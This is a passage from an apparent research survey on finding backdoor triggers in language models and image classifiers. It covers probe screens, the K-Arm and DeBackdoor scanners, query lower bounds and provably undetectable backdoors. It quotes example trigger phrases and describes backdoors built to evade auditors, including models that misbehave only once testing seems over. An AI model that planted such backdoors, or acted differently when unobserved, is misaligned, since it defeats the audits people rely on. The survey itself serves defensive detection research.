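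A trigger unlike any of the probes was much harder to detect. Lelle trained three adapters on the trigger phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X", with attack success rates between 67% and 90%. Their gaps were between 0.019 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean adapter, so the gap did not distinguish them from the clean adapter. Their mean attack rates were 0.8%, 1.4% and 1.9%, against 0.4% for the clean adapter. A threshold of 0.8% on the mean flagged two of the three. The third was exactly at the threshold and differed from the clean adapter by about one answer in 250.

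Whether a probe resembles the trigger also depends on the model. Llama adapters trained on the RFC phrase reacted mainly to its first word, "per". Lelle tested them with a longer list of 25 phrases, none of which were RFC citations. The list still detected all three adapters because nine of its phrases began with the same token, including "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which was intended as a meaningless control.

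#### How reliable the thresholds are

Four clean adapters are too few to set a reliable threshold. A fifth from the same population would have about a one in five chance of scoring higher than all of them. This seems to have happened in the experiment with the "system override" phrase, where a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 on the full probe set, above the earlier threshold of 0.025. With 60 prompts per phrase, one extra error raises that phrase's ASR by 0.017, so a single answer can change whether an adapter is flagged.

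The same thresholds did separate backdoored from clean adapters on two other base models. They flagged all six backdoored adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and all three on Llama, and did not flag the one clean adapter tested on each model.

Lelle also tried statistics that require no queries, based on the size of each adapter's weight changes. The best one perfectly separated the 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, and the best of the 19 statistics caught only nine of 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. Differences between random seeds had become larger than the effect of the backdoor. Khilar's method compares individual tokens instead of overall sizes, so it may scale differently, but this result is a reason not to assume it will work on larger models.

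### Comparing queries, access and missed triggers

The query counts below cover one suspect model. For the ranking by weights, they include the illustrative search for the rest of the phrase.

| Screen | Queries | Extra access | Result passed on | Triggers likely to be missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by weights | 0 for the ranking, about 5,400 to complete the phrase | Weights, base model, six clean fine-tunes | One token | Digits and very short words, topics, writing styles |
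| Curvature ratio | 3.6 million for the look-up that comes first | Weights and gradients, known behaviour | Filtered list of strings | Triggers missing from the look-up list or with a high ratio |
| Fixed probes | 1,260 | Known behaviour, clean adapters | A verdict and the most effective probe | Triggers unlike any probe, weak backdoors |

The fixed probes take about 0.04% as many queries as the look-up, but they test 21 phrases instead of 24,000 tokens. The weight ranking covers the whole vocabulary and saves many more queries for the same coverage, if the auditor can get or train the clean fine-tunes. The curvature ratio reduces the number of strings the auditor has to investigate after the look-up, but not the number of queries in the look-up itself.

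The ranking by weights could also find triggers that the look-up would miss. If "ledger" does nothing by itself, its ASR in a token-by-token scan will be near the background rate, and the auditor will discard it however many prompts the scan uses. The weights may still show that fine-tuning affected it. A trigger that is a topic or a writing style may have no single token that stands out, but a fixed probe set can cover it if the auditor thinks to include an example.

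An auditor with access to the weights could run the fixed probes as well as the ranking with little extra work. This would raise recall only if the two screens missed different backdoors. None of the three papers tests another's screen on the same models, so their recall figures don't show how much combining the screens would help.

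## Spending the budget adaptively across candidates

A two-stage search permanently drops any candidate that does poorly in one short test, so it can miss a working trigger that starts badly. An auditor can instead divide the budget as results come in, giving more queries to promising candidates and returning to the others when the leaders stop improving. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines ("arms") to play next without knowing what each one pays.

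*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to image classifiers. In its scanner, K-Arm, each arm is a guess about which label the attacker wants the classifier to output. Playing an arm means spending some computing time reconstructing a trigger for that label.

### One search per label or per pair of labels

K-Arm speeds up an older scanner, Neural Cleanse, which uses optimisation to reconstruct a trigger instead of testing a list of candidates. This method is called trigger inversion. Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to read any sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. The auditor doesn't know the target label, so Neural Cleanse tries each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to images of other classes. If the patch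 for one label is far smaller than the rest, that label is probably the attacker's target.

A patch consists of a pattern P, which sets the colours, and a mask M, which sets the pixels it covers and how strongly. For images x and a target label t, the optimiser minimises

L(t, f((1−M)·x + M·P)) + α·‖M‖₁.

The first term is low when the classifier f assigns the patched images to t. ‖M‖₁, the sum of the mask's values, measures the size of the patch, and α sets how much that size counts.

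A classifier with N labels needs N such searches if the backdoor works on images of every class. Some backdoors work only on images of one class, such as stop signs, and the auditor then has to search all N(N−1) pairs of original and target labels. There are 506 pairs for 23 labels and 999,000 for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. Neural Cleanse could not finish searching a 23-label model from the TrojAI competition within 15 hours. On ImageNet models, it took about 61 hours to search only the individual labels, not the pairs.

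### How an early cut loses the right label

Neural Cleanse proposes a shortcut that optimises every label for 10 steps and continues only with those that have the smallest patches. This pre-selection fails when the patch for the attacker's label shrinks slowly at first. In one TrojAI model with 14 labels, pre-selection kept five and dropped the attacker's, whose patch was still larger than most after 10 steps. In another, the attacker's label had a larger patch than many others until the fifth round of optimisation.

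ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), another scanner from 2019, narrows its search to a few neurons. It raises the activation of individual neurons on clean images, identifies those that push many images towards the same label, and reconstructs triggers from the top candidates. Shen and colleagues ran it with the top 10 neurons, but in one backdoored model the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th.

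Shen and colleagues sampled 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds to see how common slow starts are. After a short warm-up, the attacker's label had the smallest patch in only 60–70% of them. As K-Arm continued, the share rose to about 90%. A scanner that kept only the leading label after the warm-up would discard the attacker's label in about a third of models. Pre-selection should discard it less often, because the version in their comparison kept the top 20% of labels or pairs in the later rounds.

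A longer warm-up for every label would be a remedy that requires a lot of computation. Twenty rounds would mean hundreds of passes over the images for each label, and the number of rounds needed differed between the sets of models.

### How K-Arm chooses what to optimise

K-Arm starts with N arms for single labels and N(N−1) for pairs, or 529 in total for a 23-label model.

Pre-screening removes most candidates without any optimisation, by using a side effect of poisoning. The attacker adds the trigger to images from many classes and gives them all the target label. The model learns to react to the trigger, but it also associates the ordinary content of those images with the target label. That label's score therefore tends to be slightly high even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a label if its score is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. It keeps a pair if the target label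 is in the top quarter for at least 90% of the clean images of the original class. On ImageNet this reduced 1,000 single labels to 20. Later stages can't bring back a candidate that pre-screening removes.

Each remaining arm then gets two warm-up rounds. A round ends when the optimiser finds a smaller patch that still works on more than 99% of the images, or after 10 passes over the images without finding one.

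From then on, K-Arm optimises one arm per round and uses this score to choose it:

A(l) = (‖M₁(l)‖₁ − ‖M(l)‖₁) / t(l) + β / ‖M(l)‖₁.

M₁(l) is the mask of the first working patch for label l, M(l) is the current mask, t(l) is the time spent on the label so far, and β is 100,000. The first term measures how fast the patch has shrunk, and the second rewards a small patch. (The paper prints the first difference the other way round, which would penalise shrinking, but its text describes a reduction rate.)

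Suppose the patch for label A has shrunk from 2,000 to 1,900 in 20 seconds, and the patch for label B from 6,000 to 4,000 in 10 seconds. A scores 5 + 53 = 58 and B scores 200 + 25 = 225. K-Arm continues with B, although pre-selection would rank A higher because its patch is smaller. If B's patch shrinks to 250 after 60 seconds in total, its first term falls to 96, but its second rises to 400.

K-Arm picks the arm with the highest score in 70% of rounds. In the other 30% (ε = 0.3), it picks at random, so every remaining arm still has a chance. Over 100 rounds, a particular arm has a 78% chance of at least one random pick if there are 20 arms, but less than 6% if there are 529. In a long list, whether a neglected arm gets picked therefore depends mostly on the leaders' scores falling as their patches stop shrinking.

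The scan stops when a patch is small enough or the time runs out. K-Arm flags a TrojAI model if the smallest patch is below 300.

#### The symmetry test

A clean classifier can also have small patches that change its answer. If two traffic signs differ only in their central symbol, a patch resembling the second sign's symbol will make the classifier label the first sign as the second, and a patch of similar size will usually do the reverse. A planted backdoor from one class to another normally works in one direction only, so the reverse change needs a much larger patch.

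K-Arm therefore optimises a pair in both directions and divides the pair's score by that of the reverse pair. The ratio is high when only one direction is easy. Shen and colleagues apply this test only to pairs because they rarely saw the confusion in searches for triggers that work on every class.

### K-Arm's results in TrojAI

The table gives averages per model for TrojAI rounds 2 to 4. The figures for pre-selection and ABS are calculated from the results for each round.

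| Scanner | Accuracy | Seconds of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | about 32,000 |
| Fixed pre-selection | 55% | 3,467 |
| ABS | 71% | 1,162 |
| K-Arm | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 78% | 138 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry test | 89% | 278 |

Adaptive scheduling alone made the scan 18 times faster than Neural Cleanse and raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. Pre-screening made it another 13 times faster but lowered accuracy by one point. The symmetry test doubled the scan time and raised accuracy by 11 points.

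Accuracy here is the share of all models, clean or backdoored, that a scanner classified correctly. Shen and colleagues left out models whose trigger was an image filter but kept all the clean ones. Clean models therefore outnumbered backdoored ones, and a scanner that flagged few models could have fairly high accuracy. ABS had an accuracy of 71%, but its average ROC-AUC was only 0.56, little better than chance, compared with 0.90 for the full version of K-Arm.

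Comparing Neural Cleanse with pre-selection also gives little evidence of how much recall the early cut lost, because both were right only slightly more than half the time and false alarms may have hidden the difference. The Neural Cleanse figure is less well documented than the others because it appears only in the paper's text, and its entry in the results table is blank.

#### Why the exhaustive method was less accurate

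Neural Cleanse optimises as much for clean labels as for the attacker's target label, and with enough optimisation it finds small natural patches for some clean labels. Searching more pairs of source and target labels therefore creates more chances for a false alarm. If each pair in a clean model had an independent 0.2% chance of giving a patch below the size threshold, a scanner that fully optimised all 506 pairs in a 23-label model would flag 64% of clean models.

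K-Arm gives most clean pairs little time after the warm-up, so fewer of their patches become small. Shen and colleagues report that two other slow scanners, TABOR and DLTND, also produced many false alarms. The ToxScreen look-up had a similar problem with jailbreaks. Testing every candidate returns the planted trigger along with every natural weakness that resembles one.

#### Tests on hidden models

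The competition provides stronger evidence, because the organisers ran each scanner on models whose status the competitors did not know. K-Arm came first in two of the four rounds and second in the other two. Its ROC-AUC was 0.90 or 0.91, and it took between 201 and 290 seconds per model. The rules for rounds 2 to 4 allowed an average of 600 seconds per model, and Neural Cleanse ran out of time in every round.

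K-Arm also classified 13 ImageNet models correctly, six of which had backdoors affecting a single class. ABS did too, but took about 389,000 seconds per model, compared with 4,000 for K-Arm. An attacker who knew about the pre-screening could lower K-Arm's detection rate, but only by making the backdoored model less accurate.

These figures all measure GPU time, spent largely on computing gradients. They cannot be converted into query counts, and an auditor with only API access could not run K-Arm. The savings show how much working in a good order can matter, but not how many queries it would save in a search over text triggers.

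### Successive halving

K-Arm requires choosing several settings, including ε and β. A simpler rule called successive halving needs only a total budget. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) proposed it in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* for finding the best of several arms. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) used it in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* to choose settings for training machine-learning models.

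For n candidates, the rule splits the budget equally among ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. Each round gives every remaining candidate the same number of new tests, then drops the worse half. The table shows an invented example with eight candidates, one of them a working trigger, and a budget of 240 queries.

| Round | Candidates | New prompts each | Trigger's hits so far | Best rival's hits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
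| 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 of 10 (third place) | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 11 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 27 of 70 | 9 of 70 |

Keeping only the best two candidates after the first round would have eliminated the trigger. Halving kept it for another 20 prompts, which were enough to put it in the lead. An exhaustive scan with the same budget would have given each of the eight candidates 30 prompts.

Unlike K-Arm, successive halving never returns to a candidate it has dropped, so it can lose the best one for good. It reduces this risk by making the first cuts mild and basing later ones on more evidence. Some risk is unavoidable when scores settle at an unknown speed, as patch sizes do in trigger inversion. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that no method can then rule out a candidate with certainty, because one that scores poorly at first may still end up best.

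#### When halving saves queries

An even split must give every candidate enough tests to separate the best one from the next best. The budget for successive halving depends more on how hard it is to separate the best from an average candidate. In one of Jamieson and Talwalkar's examples, the final scores of n candidates are evenly spaced, and the ratio of the even-split budget to the halving budget is n² to about 4n·log₂ n. For 1,000 candidates, successive halving needs about 1/25 as many tests.

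Backdoor search often lacks this advantage. If one trigger has a high attack success rate (ASR) and thousands of ordinary strings all have a similar background rate, the gap in ASR between the trigger and its closest rival is about the same as the average gap. Adaptive spending then isn't guaranteed to save queries over an even split.

In the earlier example of 24,000 candidates, a background rate of 5% and a trigger with an ASR of 40%, halving takes 15 rounds. Testing each candidate with five prompts in the first round takes 120,000 queries. Every later round uses the same number, for a total of 1.8 million. Many of these queries are wasted, since the last two candidates would get 60,000 new prompts each.

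An auditor who stopped after four rounds would use 480,000 queries and have 1,500 candidates left, each with results from 75 prompts. The trigger would be among them about 95% of the time. This is close to the best two-stage rule calculated earlier, but Wald's sequential test reached 96% with about 235,000 queries. Halving needs more queries because it only ranks candidates against one another. After the first round it keeps 12,000 strings, even though more than half of them have no hits.

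Successive halving produces a winner even when the model is clean, so the auditor still has to confirm that the winner works. It suits searches with a graded score, such as a patch size or a token probability, where the auditor can compare candidates but does not know in advance what counts as a good score.

### Searching a classifier without gradients

Auditors who can only run a classifier need a different way to improve a trigger. Hwang and Seok note that one such method, a scanner called B3D, uses the probability of each class, while AEVA needs only the predicted label.

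*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that also uses probabilities. It is designed for an auditor who has a few clean images and one copy of the model but cannot see inside it. The auditor must specify a family of triggers to search, such as patches, faint patterns blended into the whole image, or slight warping.

#### A smoother success rate

ASR is a poor guide for improving a trigger step by step, because a small improvement usually changes no label and leaves the rate where it was. DeBackdoor replaces it with a continuous version,

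cASR = (1/b) · Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λ·δ(x))),

where the sum covers b clean images. For each image x, δ(x) is the target label's score on the triggered image minus the highest score of any other label. The value of cASR rises as the target label catches up, even before it wins. A large λ makes cASR behave like ordinary ASR.

The paper defines δ with probabilities and finds that λ = 0.6 works best. With that definition and setting, cASR could never exceed 65%, but the reported values reach 99.9%, so the scanner probably uses the classifier's raw scores instead. This would not require more access, since an auditor can calculate differences in raw scores from the logarithms of the probabilities.

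#### Simulated annealing

DeBackdoor starts with a random trigger and changes it slightly at each step, for example by altering a pixel or moving the patch. It always accepts a change that raises cASR. It also accepts some changes that lower it, but less often as the search goes on. This technique, simulated annealing, lets the search leave a mediocre trigger that no single small change would improve. AEVA and B3D use searches that move only uphill, and Popovic and colleagues, who built DeBackdoor, attribute part of its advantage to this difference.

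Simulated annealing is theoretically guaranteed to reach the best trigger if it runs for long enough, but that guarantee does not cover the 10,000 steps DeBackdoor normally uses.

The search runs separately for each target label. With 32 images per step, one label takes 320,000 queries if the scanner stores the current trigger's score instead of recalculating it. A 10-label classifier takes 3.2 million queries, nearly as many as a ToxScreen look-up, and a 100-label classifier takes 32 million. These models are small, so searching one label took about a minute or less on a single GPU, but the same search would be expensive for an auditor who pays for each API call. For two families of triggers, 1,000 steps were enough, which reduces the search to 32,000 queries per label.

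#### Results and a possible saving

Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on image classifiers from the Trojan Detection Challenge, where it outperformed all 39 competition entries. Its ROC-AUC was 1.0 for blended patterns on all four datasets and for patches on three of them. For patches on the fourth dataset, which contains handwritten digits, it was 0.9. Those patches could cover 10 × 10 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, enough to redraw the digit, so the scanner also found effective patches for clean models.

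Recall was lower for some backdoors that affect only one class. Among traffic-sign models with such backdoors, DeBackdoor flagged 76% of those with a blended trigger and 74% of those with a filter trigger, while Neural Cleanse flagged 33% and 4%. Most of the figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper, and the comparison does not include K-Arm.

DeBackdoor adapts its search within a label but gives every label the same number of steps, whereas K-Arm adapts across labels. An auditor could combine the two. For 100 labels, the scanner might run 500 steps on each, drop the worse half, and double the number of new steps per label after each cut. After four cuts, six labels would remain. Bringing those up to 10,000 steps each would make the total 213,000 steps, compared with a million if all 100 labels got 10,000. The early cuts would be risky, however, because simulated annealing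 accepts bad changes at the start, so a label's first scores poorly predict its final one. Popovic and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Adaptive search over text triggers

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly in the later rounds with larger models, but considers traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons why the image methods do not transfer easily. A text search has to choose among a huge number of separate strings, whereas an optimiser can adjust pixel values gradually. Some words also push a model towards an answer for legitimate reasons, as when "magnificent" makes a review more likely to be classified as positive. The search has to exclude such words, much as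 K-Arm has to discount natural patches.

K-Arm's lead developer and several colleagues later worked on BAIT, which scans for the attacker's output. BAIT drops unpromising first tokens early and, unlike K-Arm, never returns to candidates it has dropped.

#### Building a trigger token by token

*CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a search that builds triggers one token at a time. For each possible target class, it scores every single token and keeps the best N. It then adds another token to each of these, scores every ordering of the tokens, and again keeps the best N. The search stops when a longer trigger brings too little improvement.

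With a vocabulary of 32,000 and N = 10, the first step scores 32,000 candidates and the second up to 640,000, compared with about a billion possible two-token triggers. However, each step also discards candidates early. If neither word of a two-word trigger has any effect alone, as was probably the case for Khilar's test backdoors, the search may drop both before it tries them together. A larger N would reduce this risk but proportionally increase the number of candidates scored in the second step. A bandit rule could instead use part of the budget to extend tokens outside the top N.

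#### Letting a language model propose triggers

In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a language model proposes a trigger, receives the suspect model's loss as feedback and revises its proposal, so each guess depends on the results of earlier ones. In one example, the language model found the planted trigger "cf" after a dialogue of 3,607 tokens. That figure is the length of the proposing model's dialogue, not the number of queries to the suspect model. The example is also easy, because "cf" is a common trigger in published backdoor research and a language model may know it from its training data.

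The researchers then used the generated triggers to retrain the suspect models, which reduced the average ASR by 76.2%. The reduction measures how well the repair worked, not the share of triggers that the search recovered.

None of these methods uses a bandit rule to divide a query budget among text triggers, and no such method seems to have appeared by October 2026, although one may exist under another name. Adapting K-Arm directly would require a score that improves before a trigger fully works. Token probabilities can provide such a score for a fixed output. When the auditor sees only text and partial triggers don't affect the backdoor, a scheduler has no early progress to measure.

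## Lower bounds on queries and triggers no list contains

The query counts so far are for particular procedures, and a better procedure might need fewer queries. A lower bound is a number of queries that no procedure can go below, however well it uses earlier answers to choose the next query. Hwang and Seok derived such bounds for image classifiers in October 2026.

The auditor has a list of H possible models, one of which is the suspect, and a list of H candidate triggers. Exactly one candidate works on each model, and no two models share the same one. The auditor knows in advance how each model would respond to each candidate but not which model is the suspect. A query puts one candidate on a fixed image and returns the class that the suspect assigns to the resulting image. At the end, the auditor has to name the candidate that works on the suspect.

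Hwang and Seok construct two collections of models, FAST and SLOW, that look identical by the usual measures. Every candidate has the same attack success rate (ASR) on each FAST model as on the corresponding SLOW model. For every candidate, the same number of models in each collection return each label. The fewest queries that guarantee success are nevertheless very different:

- FAST: log₂(2H/3)
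- SLOW: H/3 − 1
- either collection, if the auditor learns only whether the candidate worked: H − 1.

The formulas hold for H = 12, 24, 48 and so on, doubling each time. For H = 3,072 they give 11, 1,023 and 3,071 queries.

### Why wrong answers carry information

With 24 models, the three budgets are 4, 7 and 23 queries. The difference comes from 16 of the models, which Hwang and Seok number from 0 to 15.

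In FAST, four of the candidates each reveal one binary digit of the model's number. Querying one of them returns label 1 if the digit is 0 and label 2 if it is 1. The attacker's target is label 0, so all these answers are misses. If the suspect is model 11, or 1011 in binary, the answers are 2, 2, 1 and 2, starting from the last digit. The auditor can then name model 11's trigger without having tried it. The other eight models return a label other than 1 or 2 on the first query, which distinguishes them from the rest, and each takes at most three queries in total.

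SLOW uses the same candidates, but each one returns label 1 for one model in the first half and label 2 for the other seven. In the second half, it returns label 2 for one model and label 1 for the other seven. Eight of the 16 models return each label, as in FAST, so the first query is just as informative. But the second query divides the models in nearly the same way as the first, so it adds little. The table shows how many models can remain in the worst case under the best strategies.

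| Queries made | FAST | SLOW | Hit or miss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | – | 1 | 17 |
| 23 | – | – | 1 |

No strategy can do better. In FAST, a query has at most two possible answers on the 16 models, so three queries can distinguish at most eight of them. In SLOW, each query can separate at most one of the eight models in the first half from the rest, so the auditor needs seven queries in the worst case. If the auditor sees only hits and misses, labels 1 to 4 all look the same, and each miss rules out a single model.

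Every query reveals the same amount in both collections if it comes first. The collections require different query budgets because successive answers overlap more in one than in the other. An auditor therefore could not predict these budgets from how much each query would reveal on its own.

#### The bound for hits and misses

The hit-or-miss bound is closest to the searches described earlier, which count how often a candidate produces the unwanted behaviour. The bound is H − 1 instead of H because the auditor knows that one candidate works and can identify the last one without testing it if the others fail. If the model might be clean, the auditor has to test the last candidate too.

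Accepting some risk of failure reduces the number of queries only a little. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the auditor still needs at least ⌈(1−δ)H⌉ − 1 queries, which is 23,039 for H = 24,000 candidates and a recall of 96%. Wald's sequential test took about 235,000 queries for the same list and recall, roughly ten times the minimum. But the bound assumes that the trigger always works and ordinary strings never do, while the calculation for Wald's test assumed that the trigger works 40% of the time and ordinary strings 5%. Group testing could go below the bound because it puts several candidates into one query.

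The bound is also lower when a model has several working triggers. In a variant where two candidate triggers work on each model and neighbouring models share one of them, the budgets for 24 models fall from 4, 7 and 23 to 3, 4 and 11.

### The same budgets in trained classifiers

Hwang and Seok checked that real neural networks can behave like the models in their proof. They trained 168 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The candidate triggers were black-and-white 4 × 4-pixel patterns in the corner of the image.

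| Models in each collection | FAST | SLOW | Hit or miss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

All 6,048 combinations of model and candidate returned the intended label on the fixed image. On 9,000 other images, each model's intended trigger was the only candidate with an ASR of at least 90%, and its ASR was never below 99.97%. The theoretical budgets therefore apply exactly to these classifiers. Their accuracy on ordinary images was at least 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the clean model they started from.

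The experiment shows that such models can exist, but not that attackers produce them. Hwang and Seok trained each classifier to give a prescribed wrong answer to every candidate that doesn't work, using about 16,000 examples per candidate. An ordinary attacker has no reason to do this, and an ordinary auditor has neither a finite list of possible models nor a table of their responses. The bounds also cover only a single source image, and the classifiers might return other wrong labels on a different one.

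A separate experiment tested whether wrong labels help in a more realistic search. The auditor looked for a working pattern in an 8 × 8 region by changing one pixel at a time, and each candidate took 96 queries. On standard backdoors, a search with 32,768 queries found a pattern with an ASR of at least 90% in 89% of trials when it used the wrong labels and in 87% when it didn't. On a type of backdoor designed to resist trigger inversion, the figures were 7.5% and 8.3%.

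The search never succeeded with either kind of feedback on a third type of model, which Hwang and Seok had also trained on near misses with normal labels. Training on near misses therefore mattered far more than what the auditor could see. The researchers developed the search on these models, so it may succeed less often on new ones.

The auditor learns nothing from wrong labels when a classifier has only two classes, like the ToxScreen safety classifiers that output "safe" or "unsafe", because every miss returns the same label. A language model's free text contains much more information, but to use it the auditor would have to know how wrong answers relate to possible triggers.

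### Triggers outside the candidate list

All these budgets assume that a working trigger is on the list. If it isn't, running each candidate on more prompts only measures the wrong candidates more precisely. The formula for drawing candidates at random divides by the share of candidates that work, so it gives no finite budget when that share is zero.

#### Long phrases

Hughes and colleagues trained some ToxScreen models to misbehave after "the year is 2027" and to behave normally after "the year is 2026". An auditor who suspects that the trigger is a date could test the same sentence with 100 different years. At 150 prompts per year, this takes 15,000 queries, less than 1% of the number required for the token look-up, but it only works if the auditor thinks to try dates.

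#### Writing styles

Inserting a string into a prompt cannot reproduce the Gen-Z slang trigger in ToxScreen, so each candidate trigger has to be a way of rewriting prompts. Testing fifty styles on 150 prompts each would take 7,500 queries, plus the work of rewriting the prompts, though the hard part is choosing the styles.

Style triggers may be easier to notice by accident, because a style has no sharp boundary. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained a backdoor with a style trigger into four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoor appeared on 76% of test prompts in the chosen style and on 18% of those outside it. At the 18% rate, an auditor who ran 20 ordinary prompts would have about a 98% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, if those prompts resembled the test prompts.

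#### People and concepts

The entity trigger in ToxScreen is any discussion of Elon Musk, including prompts that call him "the Tesla CEO". The strongest version on each of the six base models produced negative text about him in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him, and the rate on prompts without the trigger was at most 3%. Hughes and colleagues call this attack the stealthiest in their benchmark.

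Testing 1,000 public figures with 60 prompts each would take 60,000 queries, under 2% of the number needed for a look-up. Interpreting the results would be harder, because a clean model also writes more negatively about some people than about others. An auditor without a clean reference model would have to estimate the background rate of negative writing for each name.

The semantic trigger is easier to find because the backdoor trained on references to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to react to prominent American politicians in general.

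A search by concept takes fewer queries when several related names trigger the backdoor. Suppose an auditor tests 500 well-known names in random order. If only one works, finding it takes about 250 names on average. If 20 American politicians on the list all work, finding the first takes about 24. At 150 prompts per name, the average falls from about 38,000 queries to 3,600. A list with one example from each of many categories would be better than a list with many examples from a few.

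The evidence for this spread is thin, since the paper names only two politicians outside the trained concept. An attacker could also limit the spread by training the model to behave normally when a prompt mentions other politicians.

#### Situations

Some triggers are conditions that a model infers from the whole conversation, such as a user's political views. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits of models with a narrow secret loyalty exposed almost nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured.

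Hughes and colleagues consider the most dangerous triggers to be those that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, but their benchmark does not include any. A model might, for example, misbehave only when it has reason to conclude that testing is over. To test for such a trigger, an auditor would have to build a convincing imitation of real use, perhaps with a long system prompt, files and earlier messages. Listing more strings would not help, because each candidate is an entire scenario, and a single query can involve many thousands of tokens.

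### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would remain hidden even from an auditor who could try any input. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it. The proofs cover every audit whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

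#### Hiding a backdoor from queries

One construction uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company adds a checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's decision.

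An auditor without the secret key would have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor. If each message has one valid signature of 256 bits, a random guess succeeds about once in 10^77 tries. Earlier answers don't help the auditor choose better guesses.

This construction works with any classifier and requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It is undetectable to an auditor who can only run the model. An auditor with the weights may recognise the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it, but still cannot efficiently find an input that activates it. Such an audit could detect the backdoor without achieving functional recovery.

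#### Hiding a backdoor from an auditor with the weights

A different construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger, because such an auditor can also run every black-box test.

The construction applies to a simple type of classifier with one hidden layer:

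h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here x is the input, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is a weighted sum of its components. The training algorithm draws the weights gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest company follows the same algorithm but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts the value inside each cosine by about half a period, which changes the sign of every cosine and reverses the classifier's decision.

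Distinguishing these gᵢ from ordinary random numbers is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

Khilar notes that these proofs also limit trigger recovery, since an auditor who recovered a trigger could verify it and so detect the backdoor. The limit therefore covers methods that inspect weights or gradients as well as methods that use queries. After deployment, however, anyone who compares one altered application with the original can work out the secret key, because the same key works for every input.

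#### Which models the proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box result as a proof of concept. Most networks start with random weights, but training changes all of them, and the paper leaves open whether the hidden backdoor would survive. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof relies on weights from a known random distribution, which gives a natural standard for a clean model, and that it avoids the complications of signals passing through many layers.

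Later papers extend the result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only those obfuscated by cryptographic scrambling that conceals how the model works. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, this kind of obfuscation is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a practical method for modern networks, but its backdoors are only conjectured, not proven, to be undetectable.

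Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for a large class of deep feedforward networks. The backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would not reliably distinguish them. Their backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs to which the model gives unusually similar outputs, unlike the backdoors in this field's usual experiments. The proof does not show that an attacker could hide a phrase that makes a chatbot write insecure code.

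### Why poisoned training data is a different case

In all these constructions, the attacker controls more than the training examples, either editing the model directly or choosing its random numbers. Most of the language-model backdoors in this field come from fine-tuning on poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that data poisoning would probably not produce undetectable backdoors.

Kaneko gives a reason why poisoning cannot provide the same protection. The attacker labels some examples as triggered and others as normal, and training has to learn the rule that separates them. Anyone else with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. Formally, if S is the labelled sample, the defender's copy of the rule is

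h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where Train(S) is the model that results from training on S, and B checks whether the backdoor appears on input x. The copy makes no more errors than the backdoor itself. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as checking a secure signature, therefore can't enter a model through poisoned labels.

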